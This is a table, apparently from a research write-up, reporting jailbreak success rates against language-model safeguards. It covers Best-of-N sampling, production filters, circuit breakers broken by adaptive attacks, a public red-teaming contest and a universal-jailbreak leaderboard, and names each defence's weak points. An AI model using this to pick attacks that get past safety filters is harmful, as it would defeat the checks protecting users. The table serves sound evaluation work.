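| Best-of-N on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Requests with a success confirmed by people | Up to 10,000 attempts per request | 78% | Suppressed behaviour and untested inputs |
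| Anthropic's production filters | Attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight requests | 198,000 attempts over about 1,736 hours | 1 attack | Untested inputs; a threshold low enough to stop it might refuse too much |
| Circuit breakers on Llama 3 8B, then retested | Requests with a successful response | Unaltered requests and nine existing attacks; at least 160 adaptive attempts per request | 3.8%; 100% | Untested inputs and suppressed behaviour |
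| Gray Swan's November 2026 contest | Messages that produced a break | 5.7 million messages from 4,508 people | 2.8% overall; 0.3% to 11.4% by model | Untested inputs; possibly judge error at the lowest rates |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | Universal jailbreaks among random combinations | 1,000 combinations per model | 63 for Grok 4.5, 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Missing defences for Grok and Gemini; the zeros don't rule out adaptive attacks |
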